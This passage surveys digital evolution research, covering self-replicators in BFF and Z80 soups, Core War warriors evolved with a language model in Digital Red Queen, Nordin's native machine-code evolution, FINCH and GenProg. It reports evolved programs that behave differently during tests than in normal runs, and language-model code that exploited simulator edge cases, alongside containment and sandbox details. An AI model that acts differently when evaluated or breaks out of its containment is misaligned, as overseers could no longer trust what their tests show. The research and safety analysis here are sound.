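Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, returned to the question of how the first replicator appears. Versari and Agüera y Arcas had worked on the 2024 paper too. By this time they had a detector that could test each program separately, without waiting for a takeover:

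1. Put the program in the first half of a tape, fill the second half with random bytes, and run the tape.
2. Move the contents of the second half to the first half of a new tape, add fresh random bytes, and run it. Continue until there have been five runs.
3. Repeat this chain from the original program with different random bytes, to produce nine final tapes.
4. In the first halves, count the positions where at least three tapes match the original program. In the second halves, count the positions where at least three tapes match each other.
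5. Take the lower count as the score. A score of 48 or more out of 64 identifies a replicator.

The detector runs copies of copies to exclude programs that copy themselves once but whose copies are faulty. It also allows for replicators that reverse their code each time they copy it. The first half of each final tape holds a fourth-generation copy, which has been reversed an even number of times and should match the original. The second half holds a fifth-generation copy that may be backwards, so the detector compares it only with the other second halves.

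The threshold of 48 is somewhat arbitrary, but the results hardly change for any threshold above about 20. The detector misses programs that copy themselves to a different position, and it wrongly gives a high score to one program that shifts along the tape with each copy and eventually destroys its own code.

Knierim and colleagues used the detector to compare BFF with random sampling, in which programs never interact:

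| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| BFF interactions | 5 million |
| Random, with all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with the byte frequencies that BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random, with instructions making up half of all bytes | 450,000 |
| Random, with instructions or the value 64 making up half of all bytes | 94,000 |

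The value 64 helps because it makes the two heads more likely to start exactly one program length apart. With this tuned distribution, random sampling needed about 53 times fewer programs than BFF. Knierim and colleagues report a factor of 25, which matches a count of BFF's interactions rather than its programs, since each interaction changes up to two programs.

Adami and LaBar had found a similar effect in Avida. They generated a billion new programs by sampling instructions at the frequencies found in their 58 replicators of length 15, and 14,495 of the programs were replicators.

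These results show that interaction isn't necessary for a first replicator to appear. However, the fastest methods used a tuned distribution, chosen by someone who knew which bytes were instructions, while BFF started from uniform noise. A fairer comparison would also give BFF a tuned starting soup.

Sampling also replaces all 64 bytes at once, while a BFF interaction initially changes only about 1 to 2% of them. Knierim and colleagues therefore ran a second test that mutated existing programs gradually. With 1% of bytes mutating at each step, uniform mutation needed 440 million programs, and mutation with BFF's byte frequencies needed 19 million. Both were slower than BFF. Mutation with the tuned distribution needed only 990,000. BFF therefore has some advantage over untuned mutation, and the mix of bytes it writes explains only part of that advantage.

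The timing suggests that many early replicators die out. In the 2026 paper, BFF produced its first replicator after 2.5 million interactions on average, which would be about 38 epochs in a soup of 2¹⁷ programs. In most of the 2024 soups, no replicator had taken over after 16,000 epochs. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 2026 paper mainly used a variant of BFF whose copy instruction also moves a head.

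Researchers also disagree about how complex programs form. In *Evolution "Doesn't Need" Mutation*, a talk released as a podcast, Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave a central role to symbiogenesis, the merging of separate entities into a larger one. Knierim and colleagues tested the related claim that replicators can't emerge if the software prevents programs from building up through repeated mergers. They cancelled any interaction that joined copied pieces beyond a set depth. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later, but no longer took over the soup.

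### Replicators that also solve problems

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) rewarded Z80 programs for calculating correctly. They started with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each and assigned each program a polynomial to calculate, such as x² + x. Before an interaction, the emulator ran the program alone on three values of x. Correct answers raised the program's chance of interacting from 30% to as much as 100%, but it still had to copy itself.

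The first successful replicators used a chain of load and push instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell because these replicators had no room for anything else. Later replicators used `LDIR`, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. A working example needs only the four bytes `1E 20 ED B0`. The first two set the destination to address 32, where the partner program begins, and the last two are `LDIR`. This leaves 28 bytes for the calculation.

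When Cicala and colleagues disabled `LDIR` and two related instructions, programs took much longer to evolve self-copying, but they still did so using a loop around `LDD`, which copies one byte at a time. Removing the most convenient copying instructions therefore does not reliably prevent self-copying.

In a minority of simulations, programs also evolved to behave differently during the test. Cicala and colleagues had reduced the reward for programs that took many steps to calculate their answer. The emulator supplied x in a register that always contained 0 during interactions but was nonzero for 15 of the 16 possible test values. The programs checked this register and stopped early during the test, which saved steps, but kept running during interactions. As in Ofria's Avida experiment, an accidental difference between test and normal conditions was enough for this behavior to evolve.

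Short replicators like these are readable, but finding them takes work. Cicala and colleagues inspected runs and execution traces by hand, then searched the population for characteristic byte sequences. That search would miss a sequence interrupted by even one inactive byte.

### Where the copies can spread

Leaving self-copying out of the starting programs doesn't rule it out, because it can arise without being designed. To spread, a replicator needs somewhere to write its copy, and something has to run that copy later. BFF provides both by letting each program write to its partner and returning the altered partner to the soup. In Knierim and colleagues' random sampling, where every program was separate, replicators appeared but could not spread.

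BFF programs can't copy themselves to the host's files or other memory, because their heads move only along the joined tape. An ordinary processor also can't run BFF code directly. Ray's main argument for the safety of Tierra was that the same is true of its code. That argument is weaker for Z80 code, which runs on real chips. In the Z80 experiments, the emulator contains the programs by converting every address they use into a position on the joined tape.

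In Cicala and colleagues' emulator, that conversion limits `LDIR` to the 64 bytes of the two paired programs. On a real Z80 with 65,536 bytes of writable memory, the four-byte replicator at address 0, with the same starting register values, would fill the entire memory with copies of the first 32 bytes.

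## Core War: hostile programs inside a simulated memory

The purpose of a Core War program is to destroy its opponent, whereas a BFF program destroys its partner's code as a side effect of copying itself. D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney of the University of Western Ontario introduced the game in 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, which fight in a simulated memory without further help. People wrote the first warriors by hand, but hobbyists and researchers soon tried to evolve them.

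### How a battle works

The memory, called the core, is a ring that usually has 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. A simulator called MARS places the warriors at random positions and executes one instruction from each in turn. Their language, Redcode, is a simplified assembly language with one short line for each instruction. A Redcode program can read, overwrite or execute any cell, whereas Tierra's programs could write only to their own memory and their child's.

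Each warrior starts with one process, a position in the core from which the simulator executes its code. A process dies if it reaches a `DAT` instruction, which marks data. A warrior is out of the game when all its processes have died. If no warrior has won after a set number of turns, the battle is a draw, according to *CodeClash* (2025), which uses Core War to test language models.

The simplest warrior, Imp, is a single instruction:

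`MOV 0, 1`

Redcode counts addresses from the current instruction, so 0 means this cell and 1 means the next. The warrior Imp is a single instruction, `MOV 0, 1`, which copies itself one cell forward. Imp then executes the copy and continues this way around the circular memory. If it overwrites another warrior's code, that warrior's process starts executing `MOV 0, 1` too. As *The beginners' guide to Redcode* explains, this produces a tie because both sides are now Imps and neither dies.

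To win, a warrior has to put a `DAT` where its opponent will execute it. Dwarf does this with four instructions:

```
ADD #4, 3
MOV 2, @2
JMP -2
DAT #0, #0
```

The first line adds 4 to the last number in the `DAT`. The second copies the `DAT` to the cell that this number points to, which on the first pass is four cells past the original. The third jumps back to the start. Later passes put copies 8, 12 and 16 cells past the original, and so on around the ring.

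After 2,000 passes in a core of 8,000 cells, the number returns to 0, Dwarf copies the `DAT` onto itself, and the cycle repeats. In a core of 8,001 cells, the 2,000th copy would overwrite Dwarf's own `JMP` and kill the program. A reader therefore has to know the size of the core to tell whether Dwarf is safe from its own attack.

### Bombing, copying and scanning

Dwarf is a bomber, a warrior that overwrites memory without first locating its opponent. Replicators copy themselves to many places and run the copies, so an opponent has to destroy all of them. Scanners search the core for signs of another program before they attack.

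Players compare these strategies to the game of paper, stone and scissors. *Paper* describes replicators as paper, bombers as stone and scanners as scissors. A replicator can outlast a bomber by making new copies. A bomber tends to beat a scanner because the `DAT` instructions it scatters act as decoys, and because scanners are often long and easy to hit.

Scanners beat replicators using `SPL`, an instruction that starts an additional process. Each warrior gets the same number of turns regardless of how many processes it has, so a warrior with three processes runs each of them a third as often. According to corewar.info, a scanner can overwrite a replicator with `SPL` instructions, so that the replicator spends its turns on useless processes. The scanner then destroys the slowed copies.

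An instruction designed for defense can also be used to attack. Dewdney had proposed `PCT`, which would protect a cell from one attempt to overwrite it. In his follow-up column, *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, he reports that two readers independently thought of using it to protect bombs. An opponent copying itself over a protected bomb would fail to replace that cell, then die when it executed its own faulty copy. Dewdney left `PCT` out to keep the game simple.

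### Evolving warriors without language models

*evolving warriors* describes an early project that set out to breed a predator from random code. Later, David Hillis's program RedRace bred the first evolved warrior to win a tournament, according to corewar.info. But around 2001, no purely evolved warrior in the full-sized game could hold even the lowest place in the standard online rankings, called hills.

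Evolution did better on the "nano" hill, which allows 80 cells, five instructions per warrior and 800 cycles per battle, according to the settings Fizmo posted to a newsgroup in *the battle royal between cw evolvers optimizers and handc*. *Evolving Warriors for the Nano Core* (Sanchez Sanchez, Schillaci and Squillero, 2006) used a system called µGP on this hill. µGP reproduced the structure of the reigning champion without being given it, and found a self-modifying warrior with a completely new strategy.

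A small core makes the search easier. The 1994 draft of Redcode has 7,168 combinations of operation, modifier and addressing modes, and each instruction also contains two numbers. There are about 46 million different instructions if each number can take 80 values, as in the nano core, and about 459 billion if it can take 8,000, as in the standard core. A random write also hits a five-instruction opponent one time in 16 in the nano core, but only one time in 1,600 in the standard core. Early, clumsy warriors therefore win more often in the nano core, and selection can favor the ones that do.

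### Digital Red Queen

In January 2026, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI published *Digital Red Queen*, a method that evolves warriors for the standard core using a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the mutation operator. The model received a short Redcode manual and an existing warrior, and was told to improve the warrior. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her as an image for species that must keep adapting because their competitors do.

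Each run starts with one warrior and proceeds in rounds. The winner of a round becomes a permanent opponent, and the next round searches for a warrior that can defeat all the earlier ones together. Within a round, the software repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random warrior from an archive.
2. Have the language model change it.
3. Run the new warrior against the earlier champions in 20 simulations with random starting positions.
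4. Add it to the archive if it is better than the stored warrior that behaves most like it.

An algorithm called MAP-Elites sorts the archive's warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how many memory cells they use. Each square keeps only its best warrior, so a weak program with unusual behaviour can survive and later lead to a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single square, the search performed significantly worse.

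The fitness function rewards surviving and eliminating opponents. In a battle with N warriors and T time steps, the warriors still alive at each step share N/T points equally. In a two-warrior battle, each scores 1 if both survive to the end. If one dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5.

The first experiment used only one round. For each of 294 human-written warriors, the software tried 1,000 mutations to find a warrior that could defeat it.

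| Warriors tested | Result against the 294 human warriors |
|---|---|
| One written by the language model without evolution, on average | Defeated 1.7% |
| Eight written without evolution, taken together | Defeated 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors, taken together | Defeated 89.1% |
| The same group, counting ties | Defeated or tied with 96.3% (283 of 294) |
| One evolved warrior, on average, counting ties | Defeated or tied with 27.9% |

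The search found an answer to nearly every human warrior, but usually a specialised one. The total of 283 includes every human warrior that any member of the group beat or tied, and the group contains a warrior bred against each opponent. The experiments also did not test random mutations in place of the language model, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the model's knowledge of programming.

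### More rounds, broader ability

For the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran many rounds from each of 96 human-written warriors. They measured a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors it could defeat or tie one-on-one. Average generality rose over the rounds, even though each warrior evolved against only a small set of opponents. One of the two published examples defeated 254 of the 317 and tied another 14. Kumar and colleagues chose it to show how well the method can do, so it isn't typical.

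There were also 77% fewer circular rivalries, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, when new warriors faced up to ten earlier champions instead of just the latest one. The strongest warriors in the archives tended to start many processes and use relatively little memory. An opponent has to stop every process to win, so a warrior with many processes is harder to beat.

Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, though not in source code. Kumar and colleagues measured each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human-written opponents. Biologists call a comparable pattern convergent evolution, as when birds and bats evolved wings separately.

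The effect was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. The fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed more slowly as a run went on, but this is partly a result of the method, because a second opponent doubles the number of opponents while an eleventh adds only a tenth. Similar scores also don't prove similar tactics, since two warriors can beat the same opponents in different ways.

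In *Import AI 440*, Clark (2026) expects competition to drive sustained evolution of AI systems and the software around them. Digital Red Queen doesn't test that prediction directly, because the language model stayed the same and only the warriors changed.

### Predicting a warrior's success from its text

Redcode has readable instruction names, but the code often changes while it runs. Evolved warriors add another difficulty, which one line from a nano warrior bred by RedRace illustrates:

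`spl.b # 34, > 14`

The `#` makes `SPL` start the new process at its own cell, so the 34, which looks like the target, has no effect on where the process starts. `SPL` doesn't need a second address, but the `>` still adds 1 to a number in the cell 14 places ahead, which may alter another instruction.

Warriors written by a language model come with comments and with names such as "Spiral Bomber Optimized v22". These make the code look easier to follow, but Kumar and colleagues warn that the comments may be wrong. A reader has to check them against what the warrior does in the simulator.

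Kumar and colleagues also tested whether software could predict a warrior's generality from its source text, without running any battles. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its content. A linear probe then estimated the generality score from a weighted sum of these numbers. On warriors kept out of its training data, the better version accounted for about 46% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.461).

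An R² of 0.461 leaves a good deal of error. Always guessing the average score would give a typical error equal to the standard deviation of the scores, and the predictions reduce that by only about 27%, since √(1 − 0.461) is roughly 0.73. The result is still notable, because a small change in the code can reverse the outcome of a battle. The source text evidently contains information about a warrior's strength that a simple calculation can detect.

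This doesn't mean that the probe, or a person using it, understands the code. The probe might score warriors highly because they contain several `SPL` instructions, without representing what those instructions do in a particular program. If the embedded text included names and comments, a word such as "Optimized" or a high version number could also have helped the prediction. The probe also predicts an average over 317 opponents, not the winner of a particular battle or the instruction that will decide it.

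Kumar and colleagues suggest that researchers could study such probes to learn what makes a warrior effective, or use them to skip some simulations. Researchers who skipped simulations would need to check the probe's scores regularly against real battles. If those scores replaced fitness, evolution would favour any warrior whose score was too high, and the scores could rise while the warriors got no better at fighting.

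### How safe is the arena?

Kumar and colleagues recommend Core War as a safe place to study hostile programs, because the code they generate cannot run outside the simulator. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* repeats the claim. This is essentially Ray's argument that code for a virtual machine is only data on a real one. Redcode also has no instructions for files, networks or any other input or output.

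The rules also prevent a warrior from addressing any cell outside the core. The simulator divides every number by the size of the core and keeps only the remainder, so in a standard core a write to cell 9,378 lands on cell 1,378.

This protection depends on a correct simulator. Kumar and colleagues report in an appendix that they had to add safeguards to the existing Python simulator they used for Digital Red Queen, because code written by language models exploited edge cases such as exponential growth that produced "astronomically large integers". Under the usual rules, no number in a standard core can exceed 7,999, but Python integers can grow until they exhaust the available memory. Without the remainder rule, a program that started with 2 and squared it 40 times would need about 137 gigabytes to store the result.

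A warrior that did this still couldn't open a file or run on the host's processor, though it could slow or crash the experiment. Kumar and colleagues report no damage to the host. Their claim that the code can't execute outside the simulator is therefore correct.

People can also apply ideas from Core War outside the simulator. Dewdney's follow-up column describes two Italian readers, Roberto Cerruti and Marco Morocutti, who were inspired by the game to design a virus for the Apple II. It would have copied itself from disk to disk and erased a disk after 16 generations, but they decided not to release it. The game wasn't necessary for inventing a virus, though. The same column describes a high-school student, Richard Skrenta, whose virus had already infected his friends' disks.

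Digital Red Queen's warriors would make poor weapons on an ordinary computer, where the operating system normally prevents one program from writing into another's memory. The search method is much easier to transfer. It needs a model to propose changes and an evaluator to score them against opponents. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the method could be used to discover real cybersecurity exploits and defences, design biological viruses and drugs, and find weaknesses in systems before deployment. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* presents the Core War work as a foundation for applying self-improving AI to cybersecurity.

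Publishing the method probably gives attackers little they didn't already have, since Kumar and colleagues describe it as a deliberately minimal version of earlier techniques. But Core War's safety would not carry over to these applications. To score an exploit for real software, the evaluator has to run that software or a faithful copy, and a successful exploit would also work on other computers with the same software installed.

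## Native machine code and Java bytecode

Core War warriors and Tierra programs run only in simulators. Other researchers have evolved code for machines that people use in practice. Some evolved a processor's native instructions, and others evolved bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program.

### Friedberg's simulated machine

The oldest such experiment came close to using real machine code, but its computer was simulated. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1958 that Friedberg had spent part of the previous summer at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, simulating an imaginary computer called Herman on an IBM 704. The simulation also included a "teacher" and a "learner".

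Friedberg's learning procedure tried many programs on Herman. For each location in the program, it favoured the instruction most often associated with a successful result. He described the success of his first tests as limited. One difficulty is that an instruction's value depends on the others around it. For example, loading a number into memory helps only if another instruction uses that number. In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North compared runs with and without the scoring and concluded that grading individual instructions can still aid learning. Genetic programming avoids the problem by scoring whole programs.

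### Nordin's programs in real memory

In *A Compiling Genetic Programming System that Directly Manipulates the Machine Code*, Peter Nordin (1994) evolved instructions for the processor running the experiment instead of for a simulated computer. Ray had avoided this when he designed Tierra, partly because he feared breeding something like a virus.

Nordin's method relies on the fact that nearly all computers keep programs and data in the same memory, where both are just numbers. On the SPARC processors in Sun workstations, every instruction is a 32-bit integer. Nordin, in *Computer implemented machine learning method and system*, a patent, gives the example of 2953183257, which adds the contents of two registers. The evolutionary software, written in C, works as follows:

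1. It fills an array with integers that are valid instructions.
2. It treats the address of the array as the address of a function, and calls that function with the inputs of a fitness case.
3. The processor executes the integers and leaves the answer in a register, where the evaluator collects it.
4. After scoring the programs, the software treats the arrays as data again and applies mutation and crossover.

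Native machine code is fast because the processor runs it directly, without an interpreter. Fukunaga, Stechert and Mutz, who built a system that compiles evolved trees into SPARC code, found that a tree interpreter spends the vast majority of its time moving from node to node. In machine code, an addition is a single instruction. *Evolving Turing-Complete Programs for a Register Machine with Self-modifying Code* (Nordin and Banzhaf, 1995) reports speeds up to 100 times those of an interpreter written in C and up to 2,000 times those of a Lisp system.

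### What replaced the interpreter

An interpreter can omit dangerous operations, but a processor executes any valid instruction it reaches, so Nordin restricted what his software could write into the arrays.

| Restriction | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Mutation and crossover leave the beginning and end of each function alone | The evaluator loses the values in its registers, or the processor runs past the end of the program into whatever comes next in memory |
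| Crossover exchanges whole instructions | The processor reads the middle of one instruction as the start of another |
| Programs contain only instructions from an approved list | A program writes to the evaluator's memory or jumps out of its own code |
| Programs use only approved registers | A program overwrites the address to which it should return |

The protected beginning, or header, saves the evaluator's registers and passes in the inputs. The footer restores the registers, and a return instruction returns control to the evaluator. Evolution changes only the instructions between the header and footer. On SPARC, programs could use 21 of the 32 registers visible to them. Most of the others hold addresses that the surrounding software needs. In a simple version of the system, Nordin allowed only two registers and a few operations that work entirely inside the processor.

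The approved list matters because dangerous instructions can look almost the same as harmless ones. These three SPARC instructions use the registers `i0` and `i1`:

| Instruction | Integer |
|---|---|
| Add `i1` to `i0` | 2953183257 |
| Subtract `i1` from `i0` | 2955280409 |
| Write `i0` to the memory address `i0 + i1` | 4029022233 |

Each integer differs from the one above it by a single bit. A mutation that flipped bits freely could turn a subtraction into a write to an arbitrary memory address. Nordin's mutation instead replaces an operation with another from the approved list, or flips bits in an instruction's constant.

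Instruction boundaries are easy to find on SPARC, where every instruction has the same length. Nordin also used Intel processors, whose instructions vary in length. On these, the five bytes `05 CD 80 00 00` add 32,973 to a register. If a misplaced cut removed the first byte, the processor would start at `CD 80`, which on 32-bit Linux requests a service from the operating system. The number in a register selects the service, and one of the options is deleting a file. A program assembled entirely from additions could therefore contain a system call, even if system calls were not among the permitted instructions.

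The operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory, but this does not protect the evaluator, which shares its memory with the evolved programs. The operating system also carries out the evolved programs' system calls with all the permissions of the person who started the run. Even a permitted operation, such as an unguarded division by zero, can make the processor report a fault, and the operating system usually responds by shutting down the whole experiment.

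Nordin and Banzhaf's version supported jumps, loops and recursion, so it could produce programs that never stop. Researchers could link any compiled C function into it and let evolved programs call it. A single dangerous function would make the whole set of permitted functions unsafe.

Kühling, Wolff and Nordin later evolved code for Intel-style processors without constraining it. They ran the code as a separate, enclosed unit and trapped the errors it caused. This protects the experiment from crashes, but evolution has to search through far more programs that fail.

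### Removing introns from linear programs

Nordin's programs are linear lists of instructions. Withall and colleagues consider his system perhaps the best example of a linear representation that needs almost no translation, though they note that its search space is very large.

Registers make it easy to find much of the code that does nothing. The program below receives x in R1 and returns the final value of R0. To remove the code that does nothing, software works backwards from the last instruction with a list of needed registers, which at first contains only R0. If an instruction writes to a needed register, the software keeps the instruction and replaces that register on the list with the registers the instruction reads. Otherwise, it deletes the instruction.

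| Step | Instruction | Registers needed after it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | `R2 = R0 * R3` | R0 | Delete |
| 5 | `R0 = R2 + R1` | R0 | Keep |
| 4 | `R3 = R1 - 7` | R1, R2 | Delete |
| 3 | `R0 = R3 * R1` | R1, R2 | Delete |
| 2 | `R3 = R2 + 4` | R1, R2 | Delete |
| 1 | `R2 = R1 * R1` | R1, R2 | Keep |

The remaining instructions, `R2 = R1 * R1` followed by `R0 = R2 + R1`, calculate x² + x. Instruction 3 writes to the output register, but instruction 5 overwrites the result before another instruction reads it.

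The scan needs only one pass and, unlike the simplifier in PushGP, does not have to run the program. For code without branches or side effects, it is guaranteed to preserve the program's output for every input, including those outside the fitness cases. Branches require more care. If instruction 5 ran only when x was positive, instruction 3 would supply the answer for all other values of x, so the software would have to keep instructions 2 and 3 as well.

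The scan finds only instructions whose results never reach the output. It would keep `R0 = R0 + 0` at the end of the program because R0 is a needed register. Removing that line requires the arithmetic rule that adding zero leaves a value unchanged.

Introns, or ineffective instructions, often make up most of an evolved linear program. One population started with none, but crossover had made about 80% of its instructions ineffective after around five generations. Programs evolved to classify medical data contained a similar share. *Repeated Sequences in Linear Genetic Programming Genomes* reports that only a small number of instructions in bloated programs are effective. Some of these are inside long stretches of repeated code and others are outside, so a reader can't assume that repeated code has no effect.

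Systems usually remove introns from a temporary copy, run the copy on all the fitness cases, and breed from the original. If 80% of the instructions are introns, the copy has a fifth as many to execute. The original keeps its introns because they may help evolution. *An Analysis of the Influence of Noneffective Instructions in Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) examines several possible benefits, including the storage of useful code that later generations can reactivate.

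Even without introns, machine code is hard to read because one register can hold unrelated values at different times. Discipulus, a commercial successor to Nordin's system, could translate evolved machine code into Java source for people to inspect.

### How Java bytecode runs

Java compilers normally produce bytecode for the Java virtual machine (JVM), which runs on many kinds of hardware. The JVM can interpret bytecode and translates heavily used parts into native code as the program runs.

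Like Push, the JVM calculates on a stack, but it mixes numbers and references to objects on the same operand stack. Each running method (Java's name for a function) also has numbered local variables for its inputs and intermediate results.

Orlov and Sipper (2009), in *Genetic Programming in the Wild*, illustrate this with a method, `fact`, that calculates factorials. Variable 0 holds a reference to the object the method belongs to, variable 1 holds the input n, and variable 2 holds the answer, `ans`, which starts at 1. If n is greater than 0, the method calculates n × fact(n − 1). With n = 5, the stack changes as follows, with its top on the right:

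| Position | Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | `iload_1`: push n | 5 |
| 7 | `aload_0`: push the object | 5, object |
| 8 | `iload_1`: push n | 5, object, 5 |
| 9 | `iconst_1`: push 1 | 5, object, 5, 1 |
| 10 | `isub`: subtract | 5, object, 4 |
| 11 | `invokevirtual`: call `fact(4)` | 5, 24 |
| 14 | `imul`: multiply | 120 |
| 15 | `istore_2`: store in `ans` | empty |

Before the JVM runs newly loaded bytecode, a verifier checks it and rejects any method that might take a value from an empty stack, use a value of the wrong type or read a variable before anything has been stored there. The JVM does not run any part of a rejected method, whereas Push would skip only the single instruction at fault.

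Early systems handled this by using only a small part of the language. Lukschandl and colleagues used a few arithmetic and branch-like operations on a single type of number, so their system only had to track how many values were on the stack. Klahold, Frank and colleagues (1998) inserted short pieces of random code that left the stack depth unchanged. Their programs approximated functions, reconstructed images and drew digits on a seven-segment display. Method calls tended to die out of the population. Klahold and colleagues also warned that evolved bytecode might fail a particular JVM's verifier, so a program that passed one company's verifier might not load on another JVM.

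### FINCH: evolving existing Java programs

In *Flight of the FINCH through the Java Wilderness*, Orlov and Sipper (2011) describe FINCH (Fertile Darwinian Bytecode Harvester), a system for evolving ordinary Java programs that were not written with evolution in mind. It starts with copies of an existing program, the seed, and recombines pieces of their bytecode.

They rejected the more obvious approach, which was to change the source text. A grammar describes which arrangements of symbols Java permits, but not which variables exist, what types they have or whether they contain a value yet. The line `x = y;` is always grammatical, but it won't compile if `y` holds text and `x` is a number. A grammar-based system would need most of the rules in a full Java compiler to produce only valid source.

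FINCH's crossover replaces a section of bytecode in one program with a section from another, and first makes three checks:

- **Stack:** the new section must find values of suitable types on the stack and leave suitable values for the code after it.
- **Variables:** every variable that the new program reads must already contain a value of the right type.
- **Control flow:** no jump from elsewhere may land inside the section being replaced, and no jump in the new section may lead outside it.

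For example, FINCH can replace positions 7 to 11 in the factorial method with `iload_2`, which pushes `ans`. Both the old and new sections leave one integer on the stack, and `ans` already contains 1, so all three checks pass. But the method now calculates n × 1, so for an input of 5 it returns 5 instead of 120. The checks ensure that the child can run, but FINCH relies on selection to filter out programs that return wrong answers.

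FINCH's stack check would reject replacing `imul` in that child with `invokevirtual`. Both instructions take two values and return one, but `imul` needs two integers, whereas `invokevirtual` needs an integer and an object. FINCH also prevents the deletion of the instructions that set `ans` to 1, because the method would then return an unassigned variable when its input is 0.

When a swap fails, FINCH picks new sections at random and tries again. In the 2011 regression experiments, it typically needed 16 to 24 retries. Orlov and Sipper found that building every child and discarding those the JVM's verifier rejected was at least ten times slower. They also tested their rules on complex Java classes and on unusual handwritten bytecode, and every child passed verification. These tests are strong practical evidence for the rules, but they don't prove that the rules cover every case.

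### Stopping endless loops

A method that passes verification can still run forever. A time limit would be a crude remedy, because the same program might finish on an idle computer and be cut off on a busy one. Java also has no safe and reliable way to stop a running thread from outside.

FINCH counts steps instead. Before it tests a program, it temporarily inserts a call to a counter in front of every backward jump and every method call. Loops must jump backwards and recursion must call a method, so both keep increasing the count. When the count exceeds the limit, the counter raises an error that ends the test. Orlov and Sipper allowed 5,000 backward jumps for programs that add up a list and 500,000 for programs that play tic-tac-toe.

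The counter covers only the evolved code. If a program calls a library method that waits for a key press, FINCH counts the call as one step and waits for it to return, so a program with access to such methods also needs a time limit.

### Results by problem

Orlov and Sipper ran FINCH 100 times on each problem, except for the tic-tac-toe programs, where they made 25 runs for each of four faults.

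| Problem | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Find x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 99% |
| Find x⁹ + x⁸ + … + x | 100% |
| Guide an ant along a trail of food, with 500 programs | 2% |
| The same, with 10,000 programs and more generations | 35% |
| Tell apart the points of two intertwined spirals | 10% |
| Add up an array with a loop | 77% |
| Add up a list with recursion | 100% |
| Repair a tic-tac-toe program | 88% to 100%, depending on the fault |

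The figures partly reflect how much of the solution was already in the seed. The seed for adding up a list, for instance, was a recursive program with the right overall structure, but it halved each number before adding it and called itself forever when it reached the end of the list. One run fixed both faults by generation 2. By contrast, the seed for the ant problem steered around the food.

In the tic-tac-toe experiment, Orlov and Sipper put one plausible mistake at a time into a program that otherwise played perfectly. The correct program stops examining a move when `alpha >= beta`. With the two names swapped, the program won 45% of its games against a random player and lost 44%. A programmer would swap the names back, but one FINCH run produced `-beta >= -alpha`, which is mathematically the same as the original test. Crossover had copied the two negated values from the arguments of a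 recursive call elsewhere in the method.

Each of these experiments evolved a single method in a small program, and FINCH mutated only numerical constants. Orlov and Sipper left improving full-sized applications to later work.

### Turning evolved bytecode back into Java

The JVM's design follows the Java language closely, so a decompiler can often turn bytecode back into source that resembles what a programmer would write. One evolved solution for summing an array contains the line `sum = sum - (0 - list[tmp])`, which is an odd way to add a number, but a Java programmer can work it out. Orlov and Sipper restored the variable names by hand, since FINCH doesn't preserve them.

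The spiral problem produced a more striking result. Koza's earlier solution was a tree with 179 nodes, including 22 constants and 11 conditions. After some simplification by hand, one of FINCH's solutions came down to the sign of a single expression:

sin(9π²r/4 − θ)

Here r is a point's distance from the centre and θ is its angle. When Orlov and Sipper tested ten FINCH solutions on spirals with ten times as many points, seven classified every point correctly, whereas Koza's had classified 94% correctly. However, FINCH had an advantage because its seed already contained functions for calculating distances and angles, which Koza's system would have had to build from simpler operations.

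Decompiled source can also be wrong. In one solution for x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, the evolved bytecode pushed a variable's value onto the stack and then changed the variable, an order that Java compilers don't normally produce. The decompiler put the change in the wrong place. For x = 2, the bytecode correctly returns 30, but the Java source as written gives 14. Recompiling the source and comparing its results with the bytecode's would expose such a mistake.

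### What verification leaves to the sandbox

The Java bytecode verifier rules out many of the errors that could occur in Nordin's system. Bytecode can't write to a memory address it has calculated, and a jump can't land in the middle of an instruction. Other faults appear only when the program runs.

| Fault in an evolved method | Does the verifier reject it? | What can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
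| Multiplies a number by an object | Yes | |
| Takes a value from an empty stack | Yes | |
| Reads past the end of an array | No | The JVM checks each access and raises an error |
| Never stops | No | A step counter or time limit |
| Returns the wrong answer | No | The fitness function |
| Deletes the wrong file | No | A sandbox without access to the file |

Suppose an existing program reads a file through `report` and later deletes another through `temporary`. A single swap can turn `temporary.delete()` into `report.delete()`. FINCH and the verifier both accept the change because both variables have the type `File`, so the stack and the variables remain valid.

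The way FINCH breeds programs provides one safeguard. Apart from changing constants, it can only rearrange instructions that are already in the seed, so if nothing in the seed opens a file or a network connection, no descendant can acquire an instruction that does. The regression and spiral seeds contained no such instructions. But FINCH is meant to improve software that people already use, and much of that software needs to handle files. Orlov and Sipper still considered a sandbox necessary because their checks can't prevent every run-time error. If a seed can delete files, the sandbox also has to block access to any file that must not be lost.

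## GenProg: evolved repairs to C programs

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method now called GenProg. While FINCH evolved single methods in small Java programs, GenProg was used to fix bugs in existing C software, including web servers. It edits a program's source code, compiles each edited version and runs it on a set of tests. Each candidate repair is therefore an ordinary program that can open files and start other processes unless something outside it prevents this.

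### A small repair, step by step

GenProg needs the source code of a faulty program and two kinds of tests. The program fails the negative tests, which demonstrate the bug. It passes the positive tests, which represent behaviour that a repair must preserve.

Weimer and colleagues illustrate the method with a short function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction:

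```
void gcd(int a, int b) {
  if (a == 0) {
    printf("%d", b);
  }
  while (b != 0)
    if (a > b)
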